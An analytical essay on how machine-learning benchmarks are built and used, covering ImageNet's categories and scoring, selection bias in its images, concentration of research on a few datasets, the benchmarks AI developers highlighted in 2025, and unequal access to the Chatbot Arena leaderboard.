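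*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) found that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators largely shaped how annotators interpreted data. Researchers have often blamed biased labels on the annotators' own opinions instead. The study drew on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. Clients set the categories, and everyone involved tended to see applying them as a technical matter. Two companies are a small sample, and neither worked on ImageNet. Still, the finding fits ImageNet's procedure, in which workers voted on every picture using categories they had no say in choosing.

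### A thousand classes and many dogs

The organisers revised the contest's categories twice. In 2010 they drew 1,000 synsets at random from those available and removed the ones that seemed too obscure. No class could contain another, so the set could not include both "dog" and "whippet". In 2011 they replaced 321 classes, partly because the new task needed objects one could draw a box around, which ruled out classes such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. The list has not changed since, and the dataset has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

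The organisers count 120 dog breeds among the contest's 1,000 classes. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, give the figure as 147, the same number of dog categories that Deng and colleagues reported for the whole database in 2009. The organisers' count is probably the right one for the contest. On either count, at least 12% of the score on this benchmark of general object recognition depends on recognising dogs.

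This matters for the ranking, because accuracy is a weighted average. If a model labels a share $a_c$ of the images in class $c$ correctly, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_{c} w_c\, a_c$$

where the weights $w_c$ add up to one. ImageNet has 50 validation images for every class, so each class has a weight of 1/1,000. Giving all classes the same weight may look like declining to choose, but adding more classes of one kind of object gives that kind more weight.

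Take two invented models. Model X gets 90% of the dog images right and 70% of everything else. Model Y gets 60% of the dogs and 74% of everything else. Their overall scores depend on how many dog classes there are:

| Dog classes in the benchmark | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 of 1,000 (Salaudeen and Hardt's count) | 72.9% | 71.9% | X |
| 120 of 1,000 (the organisers' count) | 72.4% | 72.3% | X |
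| 30 of 1,000 | 70.6% | 73.6% | Y |
| 10, with all the other classes kept | 70.2% | 73.8% | Y |

The two models tie when dogs make up about 11.8% of the classes. There would have been about 30 dog breeds before the organisers swapped in 90 more to test fine distinctions, so the swap would have moved X from second place to first without any change to either model. A dog breeder might reasonably prefer X and almost anybody else Y, but a leaderboard shows only a single number.

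Real models seldom differ this neatly, or by this much on dogs. The example shows that the mix of classes can decide a ranking, but not that it has decided many.

### Counting mistakes

Having only one label per image made scoring awkward. If a picture shows a strawberry and an apple and the label is "strawberry", a program has no way of knowing which to name. The organisers therefore let each program give five answers and counted the image as correct if any of them matched. For image $i$ with label $C_i$ and answers $c_{i1},\dots,c_{i5}$ in order of confidence, let $d_{ij}$ be 0 if $c_{ij}=C_i$ and 1 otherwise. Over $N$ images,

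$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j\le 5} d_{ij}, \qquad \text{top-1 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{i1}.$$

If a picture of a fruit bowl is labeled "strawberry," a program that answers "apple" first and "strawberry" second makes a mistake under the top-1 measure but not the top-5 measure. The top-5 measure doesn't penalize the program for naming another object in the picture first, but it is also more lenient when the picture shows only one object. Given a picture of a single terrier, a program can list five breeds and be counted right if one of them fits. Tsipras and colleagues found that this inflates top-5 accuracy on images of single objects.

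Both measures count every wrong answer as equally bad. For the first two years the organisers also used a hierarchical error, which depended on how far up the WordNet tree one had to go to find a category containing both the program's answer and the right one. Mistaking a dog for a container ship therefore added much more to the error than mistaking one breed of dog for another.

They dropped it, along with top-1 error, because all three measures ranked the entries in the same order and top-5 was the simplest. The matching rankings are good evidence that the choice of penalty had little effect on who won those early contests, but they don't show that it could never matter, because the entrants were few and the measures were closely related. All three ignored training cost, speed and how many examples a method needed. Under top-5 scoring, a program would have gained nothing by learning to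 make only harmless mistakes. The contest's preference for top-5 did not last. Volkov and colleagues describe top-1 accuracy as the most widely reported measure in visual recognition today.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) later proposed a metric closer to the original problem. Their "ReaL accuracy" counts a program's first answer as correct if it matches any of the image's labels. They had a group of models propose labels for the validation images. Where all the models agreed with the original label, they kept it without human review. For the other images, about half of the 50,000, five people assessed each proposed label. This left 57,553 labels on 46,837 images. They discarded the other 3,163 images, on which no label survived, so this metric also depends on a choice about which images to count.

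### The same categories with different pictures

Making some of these choices differently can show what effect they had. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, kept ImageNet's categories but chose new images for them from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with their captions. They selected images by caption alone. The caption had to contain one of the category's names and be close in meaning to its WordNet definition, as measured with CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents text and images as lists of numbers that can be compared. The second condition matters because on most web pages that mention "puma", the word refers to the clothing brand, not the animal.

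About 21 million images met the first condition. Shirali and Hardt then applied the second and removed images that had more than one label, unsafe content or the category's name printed in them. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, had 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet when every class had equal weight. When Shirali and Hardt weighted each class by how often it appeared in LAIONet, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points, partly because the models did worse on more common objects. This is the same problem as in the dog example, but with real models. Neither weighting is correct in general. Someone running a photo search service would care most about accuracy on objects people often photograph, while a biologist surveying rare birds would not.

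Shirali and Hardt tested whether the LAIONet pictures were simply harder by using CLIP, which had not trained specifically on ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy on the two datasets differed by only 2%. But in almost two-thirds of the classes, the LAIONet pictures were significantly more varied than the ImageNet pictures, and models did worst in the classes where this difference was largest.

They attribute this to selection bias. Let $X$ be an image, $Y$ its class and $S$ the decision to include it. A dataset builder wants images that are typical of the class, which means that

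$$p(X \mid Y=y,\, S=1) \approx p(X \mid Y=y).$$

If the decision to include a photo depends only on a short caption, it should be roughly unrelated to how the dog looks, because a caption like "our whippet at the beach" gives little information about that. If people look at the picture before they decide, they can favour some whippets over others. They agree more quickly on a dog standing side-on in good light than on one curled up under a blanket, so the dataset ends up with more of the first kind.

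Three further experiments support this explanation. ImageNetV2 comes in three versions, whose images were approved by 73%, 85% and 93% of workers on average. Versions with higher approval had more similar images within each class and more closely resembled ImageNet. The version with the lowest approval was about as varied as LAIONet. Shirali and Hardt also used the original Flickr text, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's training images. In some cases the text fitted many other categories better than the official one, so text alone could hardly have led to the choice. Finally, for each of these texts, they found the LAION image with the most similar text. These images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of classes.

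The evidence has weak points. CLIP helped to filter LAION, so it may have an advantage on LAIONet that makes the pictures look easier than they are. Repeating the selection with a different text model gave an even larger drop of 10 to 15 points, which partly answers this concern. The recovered Flickr text may be incomplete, and many texts had no close match in LAION. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the workers' votes from that of the search engines, which may have used visual features too. But the link between agreement and variety is hard to explain without the voting. The voting rule was meant to make the labels trustworthy, but it also made the pictures more stereotyped, even though the builders had told the workers to accept cluttered ones.

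### Preferences across computer vision

ImageNet's builders had common priorities. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) sampled 113 datasets from a list of roughly 500 in computer vision and studied the 114 publications that describe them. They applied a fixed set of questions to the publications, such as who labelled the images, what the work paid and whether an ethics board had reviewed it. They then looked for themes in what the publications praised, justified or left out.

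They conclude that dataset authors tend to value efficiency over care. Papers typically explain how a team collected labels quickly and cheaply, but say much less about how it treated the annotators or the people in the pictures. Deng and colleagues' voting scheme, an ingenious method for buying no more votes than necessary, is a good example of the concern for efficiency.

Authors also value universality over context. They present a dataset as covering the visual world in general rather than saying which places, people or uses it suits. The 2009 ImageNet paper, for example, refers to the "most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". A team that built a dataset of Lagos street signs for local drivers would make a smaller claim that is much easier to check.

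Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna describe a preference for impartiality over positionality, the way someone's background shapes what they see. Papers commonly treat the positionality of the people who make the judgments as a source of error to remove, for example by majority vote, and seldom describe it. Volkov and colleagues, however, report that all their annotators came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece or Latvia and may have missed nuances in classes such as "abaya", a robe that many Muslim women wear.

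The remaining preference is for model work over data work. Authors often treat a dataset mainly as a way to train and compare models, and give less space and credit to collecting, documenting and maintaining it. This probably strengthens the other three preferences, since a researcher who gets little credit for careful data work has good reason to finish it quickly.

The study shows what authors wrote, which is only indirect evidence of what they did. Conference papers have page limits, and a team might have paid its annotators well without mentioning it. The sample also contains exceptions to each pattern, and sorting passages by the values they express requires interpretation. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna acknowledge that their own positions shaped how they read the papers. Even so, the omissions matter, because a researcher who downloads a dataset learns about its methods mainly from the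 paper and cannot account for what it leaves out.

### The need for shortcuts

A dataset builder could reply that large shared datasets are impossible without shortcuts like these. Asking about each of 200 kinds of object in 60,000 images takes 12 million questions, which Russakovsky and colleagues put at 80 times the effort of checking one label in each of 150,000 images. ImageNet has five times as many classes and over a million images. Tsipras and colleagues, who criticise the resulting labels in detail, agree that the size of such datasets makes meticulous curation "virtually impossible". They took a shortcut themselves, using existing models to narrow the 1,000 classes to a short list for each image before asking annotators to choose.

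Small, carefully made datasets have drawbacks too. PASCAL VOC had more thorough labels but only 20 classes, and a method that can tell 20 things apart may fail on 1,000. Shortcuts may also do less damage than they seem to to a benchmark's main purpose, which is comparing methods. Salaudeen and Hardt found that models kept their ranking on a dataset with no human labels, which suggests that these comparisons can hold despite a good deal of noise.

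The reply explains why each image has one label and why non-experts did the checking. It partly explains the use of WordNet, since a ready-made list of nouns saved years of work. But it does not explain why the dataset includes 90 dog breeds, because images of 90 breeds cost no less to collect than images of 90 kinds of tool. Money was also not the reason for dropping the hierarchical error, which a computer can calculate from labels the organisers already had.

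Careful design can also lower the cost of labelling. To get complete labels for the task with 200 kinds of object, the organisers arranged their questions in a tree. If a worker answered that a picture contained no animal, there was no need to ask about cats, dogs or any other animal. This made full labelling affordable for tens of thousands of images. Volkov and colleagues have now relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with seven people and help from recent models. They did not attempt the training set, which is about 25 times larger, so scale still limits what careful annotators can do.

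## How research gathers on a few datasets

Few research groups could hire 49,000 people to label photographs, as ImageNet's builders did, so most choose from the thousands of datasets that already exist. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how machine learning researchers spread their work over these datasets between 2015 and 2020. Their work was heavily concentrated on a few datasets, and became more so over the period. Since then, companies that build large AI models have taken over much of the choosing from researchers who publish papers, which makes it harder to tell whether the trend has continued.

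### Why researchers reuse known datasets

A researcher with a new method for spotting plant diseases in phone photographs needs older methods' scores on the same data to show that hers is better. For a famous dataset, those scores are already published. On an unfamiliar one, she would have to run every rival method herself, and a sceptical reader could suspect that she hadn't tried hard to make the rivals work.

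Reviewers add to the pressure. Bernard Koch, the study's lead author, said in an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that an author may know of a more suitable dataset but still need a widely recognised one to give the paper legitimacy. He suggested that on some tasks, perhaps five graduate students could read a paper and its code closely enough to judge the contribution. Everyone else can read the score, but it is only useful to people who know what a good score looks like. This is Koch's testimony rather than a count of what reviewers ask for, but it fits the field's long habit of ranking methods by score.

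New datasets are also expensive. According to Koch, a really good one can cost millions of dollars. Some require data that few organisations hold, such as medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. Data work also tends to earn less credit than model work, as Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna found in computer vision.

Koch and colleagues suggest that these pressures produce a "Matthew effect", a term from the sociology of science for the tendency of recognition to go to those who already have it. Each paper that uses a dataset adds a published score to compare against and makes the dataset more familiar to reviewers, so the next author has more reason to use it.

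A toy model shows what this requires. Suppose three datasets have 80, 15 and 5 uses so far, and the chance that the next paper uses dataset $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $x_i$ is its number of past uses and $\alpha$ sets how strongly popularity counts. If $\alpha$ is 1, the leader has an 80% chance of getting the next paper. Its expected share then stays at 80%, so an early lead lasts but does not tend to grow. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, the leader's chance rises to 91% and its share will climb. Among a fixed set of datasets, then, this kind of feedback raises concentration only if popularity counts more than proportionally, for example because reviewers insist on the best-known dataset and don't much care about the others.

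Koch and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and concentration could also rise because researchers recognise the best dataset and move to it. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy, since a community has to work on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is a valid test, and has to agree on it before scores can measure progress.

### Measuring concentration

The study uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income. If a community uses $n$ datasets and dataset $i$ has $x_i$ uses, with mean $\bar{x}$, then

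$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The top of the fraction adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice. The bottom scales the result so that it doesn't depend on the total number of uses. A value of 0 means all datasets get equal use.

If three datasets are used 80, 15 and 5 times, the differences between them are 65, 75 and 10. These add up to 150, or 300 with each pair counted twice. The mean is 33.3, so the denominator is $2 \times 9 \times 33.3 = 600$, and $G$ is $300/600 = 0.50$.

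That understates the inequality, because with three datasets $G$ cannot exceed two-thirds even if nearly every paper uses the same one. Koch and colleagues therefore apply a small-sample correction:

$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1}\,G$$

Here the correction multiplies 0.50 by 3/2, giving 0.75. With exactly three datasets, the corrected figure is the largest share minus the smallest. If the three datasets were used 70, 20 and 10 times, it would be 0.60.

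### The rise from 2015 to 2020

Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the datasets and tasks they used. Researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory ran it, anyone could add entries, and software searched for further uses of each dataset. The team downloaded the catalogue in June 2021, when it listed 4,384 datasets, and collected 60,647 papers associated with those datasets.

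The automatic matches were noisy, because the software could link a paper to a dataset just because the paper mentioned it several times. Koch and colleagues kept a use only if the paper and the dataset shared a task label. They also dropped datasets that only their creators had used. To avoid counting the same use under both a broad task and its subtasks, they worked with broad tasks such as image generation, and kept only the larger half of these. This left 133 tasks, 2,063 datasets and 49,008 uses in 26,691 papers.

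Koch and colleagues fitted a beta regression, a statistical model for outcomes between 0 and 1, because a simple plot of the yearly Gini coefficients could mislead. New tasks may look concentrated because they have had little time to collect datasets, and the number of papers per task changed from year to year. The model predicted each task's corrected Gini in each year from the year, the task's size and age, and whether it belonged to computer vision, language processing or general methods. It also gave each task its own baseline, so that a task concentrated throughout would not look like a trend.

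The model predicts that the Gini for a task of average size and age rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The median Gini across tasks had reached 0.60 by 2020. For comparison, the study cites World Bank income Ginis of about 0.25 in Slovenia, 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa.

The rise in concentration remained when Koch and colleagues replaced the Gini with an entropy-based measure of evenness, and it remained for all but the smallest tasks when they included all 269 broad tasks. The level of concentration depended more on choices of method. Pooling the years gave a median Gini of 0.72 for the 133 larger tasks and 0.65 for all 269. Adding more than a thousand subtasks lowered the median to 0.48, but the typical subtask had only seven papers, and Koch and colleagues advise against reading much into that figure.

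Incomplete coverage is a more serious limit. Papers With Code included 58.9% of the 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020. Those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly less influential. But coverage rose from 38.9% for 2015 papers to 68.8% for 2020 papers as concentration also rose, so the change in coverage could have distorted the measured trend. Controlling for task size should remove some of any such distortion, but perhaps not all.

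The Gini also does not measure how many datasets a community uses. Koch told AIhub that communities were using "fewer and fewer benchmark datasets", but the statistic does not support that claim. If ten new datasets with one use each are added to the three with 80, 15 and 5 uses, the community has thirteen datasets instead of three and the leader's share of all uses falls from 80% to 73%, yet the corrected Gini rises from 0.75 to 0.85. The addition of more rarely used datasets can raise the Gini even if the leader gains no uses.

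By a conservative count, about 3,760 datasets in the catalogue had fewer than five papers each, while eight had more than 500: ImageNet, MNIST, COCO, CelebA, Cityscapes, KITTI, SQuAD and Penn Treebank. Most papers use a few datasets, and paying people to make more datasets would not necessarily reduce this concentration.

### Borrowed datasets

Researchers often test on a dataset built for another task. ImageNet's builders designed it for recognising and locating objects, but researchers now also use it to test programs that generate pictures. Koch and colleagues measured this borrowing by calculating the share of a task's papers that used datasets from other tasks, and the share of the task's datasets that researchers had created specifically for it.

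| Field | Papers using borrowed datasets (median task) | Datasets created for the task (median task) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

The two columns can both exceed half because one counts datasets and the other counts how often papers use them. A community with five datasets of its own and three borrowed ones has created 62.5% of the datasets it uses, but most of its papers may still use the borrowed three. Researchers had built datasets for their own tasks, and many of their colleagues tested on better-known ones instead, so a shortage of purpose-built data does not fully explain the borrowing.

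Image generation is an extreme case. Only 7.49% of its papers tested on datasets developed for the task, and of the most popular datasets, only FFHQ, a collection of faces, was one of these. Photographs that work well for testing whether a program can identify a dog are not necessarily a good standard for judging the pictures of dogs a program generates.

Borrowing can be useful, and Koch and colleagues credit the sharing of datasets with helping methods advance. Their data do not separate cases where researchers add new labels to old images to suit the new task from cases where they reuse a dataset unchanged, though unchanged reuse probably poses a greater risk to construct validity. The data were also too sparse to show whether borrowing had become more or less common.

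Researchers in language processing borrowed datasets much less than those in other fields and created more, and in the regression, concentration rose more slowly there. Koch and colleagues offer possible explanations without choosing between them. Language communities in the sample were larger, with a median of 76 dataset uses against 55 elsewhere, and might have been more cohesive. Text may also be easier to collect and label than images. The slower rise in concentration is the least secure of their findings, because it lost statistical significance when they included all 269 broad tasks. The difference in borrowing remained, although the median for language rose to 40%.

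### Twelve institutions

Koch and colleagues also traced datasets to the institutions that introduced them, using the affiliation of each dataset paper's last author. More than half of the 43,140 uses were of datasets from twelve institutions, most of them elite and Western. The Gini coefficient across institutions had risen above 0.80.

Under a looser rule for counting uses, the number of institutions fell to nine. From most used to least, they were Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, the Max Planck institutes, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Princeton's first place presumably owes much to ImageNet, whose builders introduced it while working there.

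Koch told AIhub that one or two datasets accounted for most of the uses credited to each of the dozen institutions. The concentration of use in a few institutions therefore largely reflects its concentration in a few datasets, and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Assigning a dataset to one author's employer also leaves out collaborators at other institutions.

Koch argued that universities and companies tend to study problems relevant to themselves, and that datasets from other parts of the world might have directed attention to different problems. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets, with about a third of the uses, were funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. The study shows that these institutions had an opportunity to steer research, but not that they used it. Koch and colleagues say that evidence of such steering was beyond the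 scope of their paper.

### The end of Papers With Code

Nobody can now update these figures from the live catalogue, because Papers With Code closed in July 2025. Meta shut the site down, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by Codesota, one of several would-be successors. The site's data remain public, according to the online course company Coursera, but the leaderboards are gone. The old address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

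In *Reviving Papers with Code*, a Hugging Face employee who posts as nielz_r describes an attempt to rebuild the site. AI agents read papers and draw up the leaderboards, and he checks the results. He began with high-impact papers that he already knew held top scores. That is a sensible way to rebuild a leaderboard, but a collection of top-scoring papers cannot show how researchers choose datasets for ordinary papers.

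No study seems to have repeated the Gini calculation for the whole field on papers published since 2020. Someone could use the archive to extend it to mid-2025, but the calculation still wouldn't capture a change in where the most watched scores appear. Companies such as OpenAI and Google now announce results in blog posts and press releases, often without a research paper.

### The benchmarks that companies highlighted in 2025

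Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied those announcements in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They chose eleven developers based on their standing on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and whether Stanford's AI Index listed their models as notable. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai).

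*Benchmarking cultures 25* is a hand-compiled dataset of the benchmarks highlighted in 139 model releases from 2025. According to its published notes, a benchmark counted as highlighted only if the developer named it and gave a score in a main table or figure. The dataset merges minor variants of the same benchmark, and most of the analysis treats different sizes of one model as a single release. It leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release.

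The developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics contest for school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%.

Baack and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by a score that combined the number of developers with the number of releases, so that a company with many releases could not dominate the ranking. AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers but eighth among Chinese ones.

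They read this as fragmentation. If each company reports a different set of scores, customers can't tell which model is better, and the main advantage of a shared benchmark is lost. The companies also disagreed about what the shared tests measured. LiveCodeBench's creators built it to test programming, but companies presented it that way in only 53.7% of the releases that highlighted it. In others, they classified it as a test of reasoning or of the ability to act as an agent, and Alibaba at one point listed it under "text".

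They examined five popular general-knowledge benchmarks more closely and found similar looseness in the tests. The five were GPQA Diamond, MMMU, Humanity's Last Exam, and two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. At least one of the five leading general-knowledge benchmarks, which also include a translation of MMLU, appeared in 74.5% of releases.

All five benchmarks distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none of the papers that introduced them defines the difference. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam were designed to contain questions that nobody could answer by searching the web. Baack and colleagues object that this confuses facts that are hard to find with problems that are hard to solve. A model trained on the obscure fact could answer without reasoning.

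They trace some of the vagueness to interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. MMMU and MMLU-Pro were meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", which a framework by Google DeepMind researchers defines as matching at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. The framework does not specify which tasks or which adults, so a benchmark can follow it and still leave unclear what a high score means.

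GPQA is also a clear case of borrowing. Its creators designed it for experiments in "scalable oversight", the problem of how people can supervise an AI system when they cannot easily check its answers, so they needed questions that experts could answer but other intelligent people could not. Companies now quote GPQA scores as a measure of scientific ability, which the test may well capture.

The study covers one year, so it cannot show whether the companies' choices were becoming more or less alike. One author assigned each benchmark to a category, and the others reviewed the assignments. Baack and colleagues describe the highlighted scores as partly marketing, which seems right for announcements. But the companies presumably run many tests they don't mention, so the announcements don't show how carefully they test their models in private.

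### Many names and few kinds of task

Baack and colleagues found that 63% of benchmarks were named by only one company, while Koch and colleagues found research concentrated on a few datasets. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Koch and colleagues counted uses of datasets in research papers, task by task, whereas Baack and colleagues counted the benchmarks named in company announcements, across all tasks. A research paper on one task may report a few scores, but a release of a general model can list dozens, which leaves room for unusual choices.

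A long list of rarely used benchmarks can also have a high Gini, as the example with ten neglected datasets showed. If each release counts as one use, the shares that Baack and colleagues report imply a coefficient of roughly 0.5 to 0.65 across the 231 benchmarks. The exact value depends on how often developers used the benchmarks between the most and least popular. The figure does not continue the earlier series, because the units differ, but it means that fragmented choices and concentrated use coexisted in 2025.

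Counting benchmarks by name can also exaggerate variety. If ten companies each wrote and used their own test of school mathematics, the count would show no concentration, though all ten tests would reward the same skill. The fifteen most popular benchmarks of 2025 overlap in this way, but less completely. Four consist of mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and MATH). Three more are MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and its translation MMMLU. Ten of the fifteen test mathematics at least in part, and three test programming.

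The five general-knowledge benchmarks draw 30.4% of their questions from natural science and mathematics, compared with 18.8% from humanities and social sciences and 3.1% from art and design. Mathematics alone makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology. These subjects appeal to test builders because their questions more often have one answer that a computer can check. As a result, the "general knowledge" in these scores is mostly knowledge that suits automatic marking.

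As 2025 went on, companies highlighted mathematics and programming benchmarks less often and tests of agents more often. All twelve benchmarks for strategic planning appeared that year. These tests set a different kind of task, so they widen the range of what is measured, even though some new benchmarks replace ones that models had nearly mastered.

A field can use many benchmarks overall and still rely on one or two for a particular topic. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked which of 56 benchmarks developers used in eleven commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. MMLU or MMLU-Pro appeared in eight, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Three releases used benchmarks for social bias, and in each the accuracy score from the BBQ test was either the only measure of bias or one of two. Baack and colleagues found no bias or safety benchmarks in the announcements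 they studied, but they note that developers usually report such results in model cards, which their study excluded.

### Who chooses the benchmarks now

In the period that Koch and colleagues studied, conference authors and reviewers mostly chose which benchmarks were used. Model developers now have a large part in that choice, and they also write more of the benchmarks. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks highlighted in 2025, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published that year, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

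A company can write its own test in good faith. It may know better than a university what its customers do, and it can afford to hire experts. But it also decides which abilities to test, and it can choose them knowing where its next model is strong.

Outside criticism seems to have had limited influence on these choices. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in Baack and colleagues' data came after that report. The exam had come out only that January, and a new benchmark normally gains users over its first year, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though it does show that the criticism did not stop companies from using the exam.

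Independent researchers now also follow the companies' choice of benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for faults in widely used tests. For part of its sample, the team took the benchmark tables from release reports by Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, merged different names for the same test, and kept those that at least two of the reports cited. This is a reasonable way to find the tests that matter most, but it also draws more attention to the companies' favourites. This is another case of the Matthew effect, though here the attention is scrutiny.

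### Unequal access to a leading leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which Baack and colleagues used to choose their developers, has had more influence than most single benchmarks. It has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

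$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

On the scale commonly used for such scores, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decided votes. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly if they have opponents in common.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies had much better access to the leaderboard, even though in principle it should suit small developers, who can submit a model without having their own dataset. They combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say the study grew out of that experience.

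"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies could test several unnamed versions of a model at once on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested any in that period.

Picking the best of several results inflates the score even if the versions are identical, because each measured score includes some luck. If $\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N$ are the measured scores of $N$ equally good versions, then

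$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big]$$

for any single version $k$. With a margin of error of about 20 points either way, the best of ten identical models would on average score about 15 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also ran simulations but report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

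The leaderboard's organisers, LMArena, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. They noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The organisers have the better case on the size of the effect. However, the overlap does not answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from that kind of chance difference until enough new votes come in.

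If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one gives users a better model, and the organisers see that as a service. But a company that can prepare 27 versions benefits more from it. The organisers say that their policy, public since March 2024, lets any developer test as many models as the system can handle, and that they tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues maintain that only some developers knew of the option. Both claims could be true if the policy was published but few people outside the large companies had noticed it.

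Access to data was also unequal. Each vote comes with a real user's request, which a developer can study or train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the contests, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small company.

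The organisers countered that open models made up 40.9% of the total. Singh and colleagues' own figure is close to this, at 38.6%, once it includes the 8.9% they counted separately for models whose developers had released more than the weights.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of the data to test how much it helped. They then compared each copy with a Llama model of similar size on 500 requests from the leaderboard, using another AI model as the judge.

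| Share of leaderboard data in training | Wins against the Llama model | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU did not improve. The organisers correctly object that a test with 500 fixed requests and an AI judge differs from the live leaderboard, so the experiment doesn't show how many places a company would gain there. But it does suggest that training on the data makes a model's answers more appealing to this particular audience without making the model better at exam questions. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, so a developer with one month's requests has already seen part of the next month's test.

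The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, presented at NeurIPS, keeps the main figures but no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI in its summary. Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing in contests, while the official list of retired models included only 47. The organisers have since changed some of their practices. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, they list every retired model publicly and mark the score of a model tested before its release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

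Arena did not adopt the proposals to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions. A developer may still test several unnamed versions and withdraw any of them, and Arena gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. In Cohere's own trial, going from one version to three raised its share of requests from 5.9% to 19.4%.

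## How ImageNet changed what counted as a good result

When a field relies on a few benchmarks, a single result on one of them can have a large effect. The best-known case is ImageNet's 2012 contest, which a neural network won by a wide margin. Dotan and Milli argue that this win changed how researchers judged methods as well as which methods they used. The contest's records support part of their argument well. Later experiments bear on the related question of whether different methods would have won on a different dataset.

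### From commitments to standards

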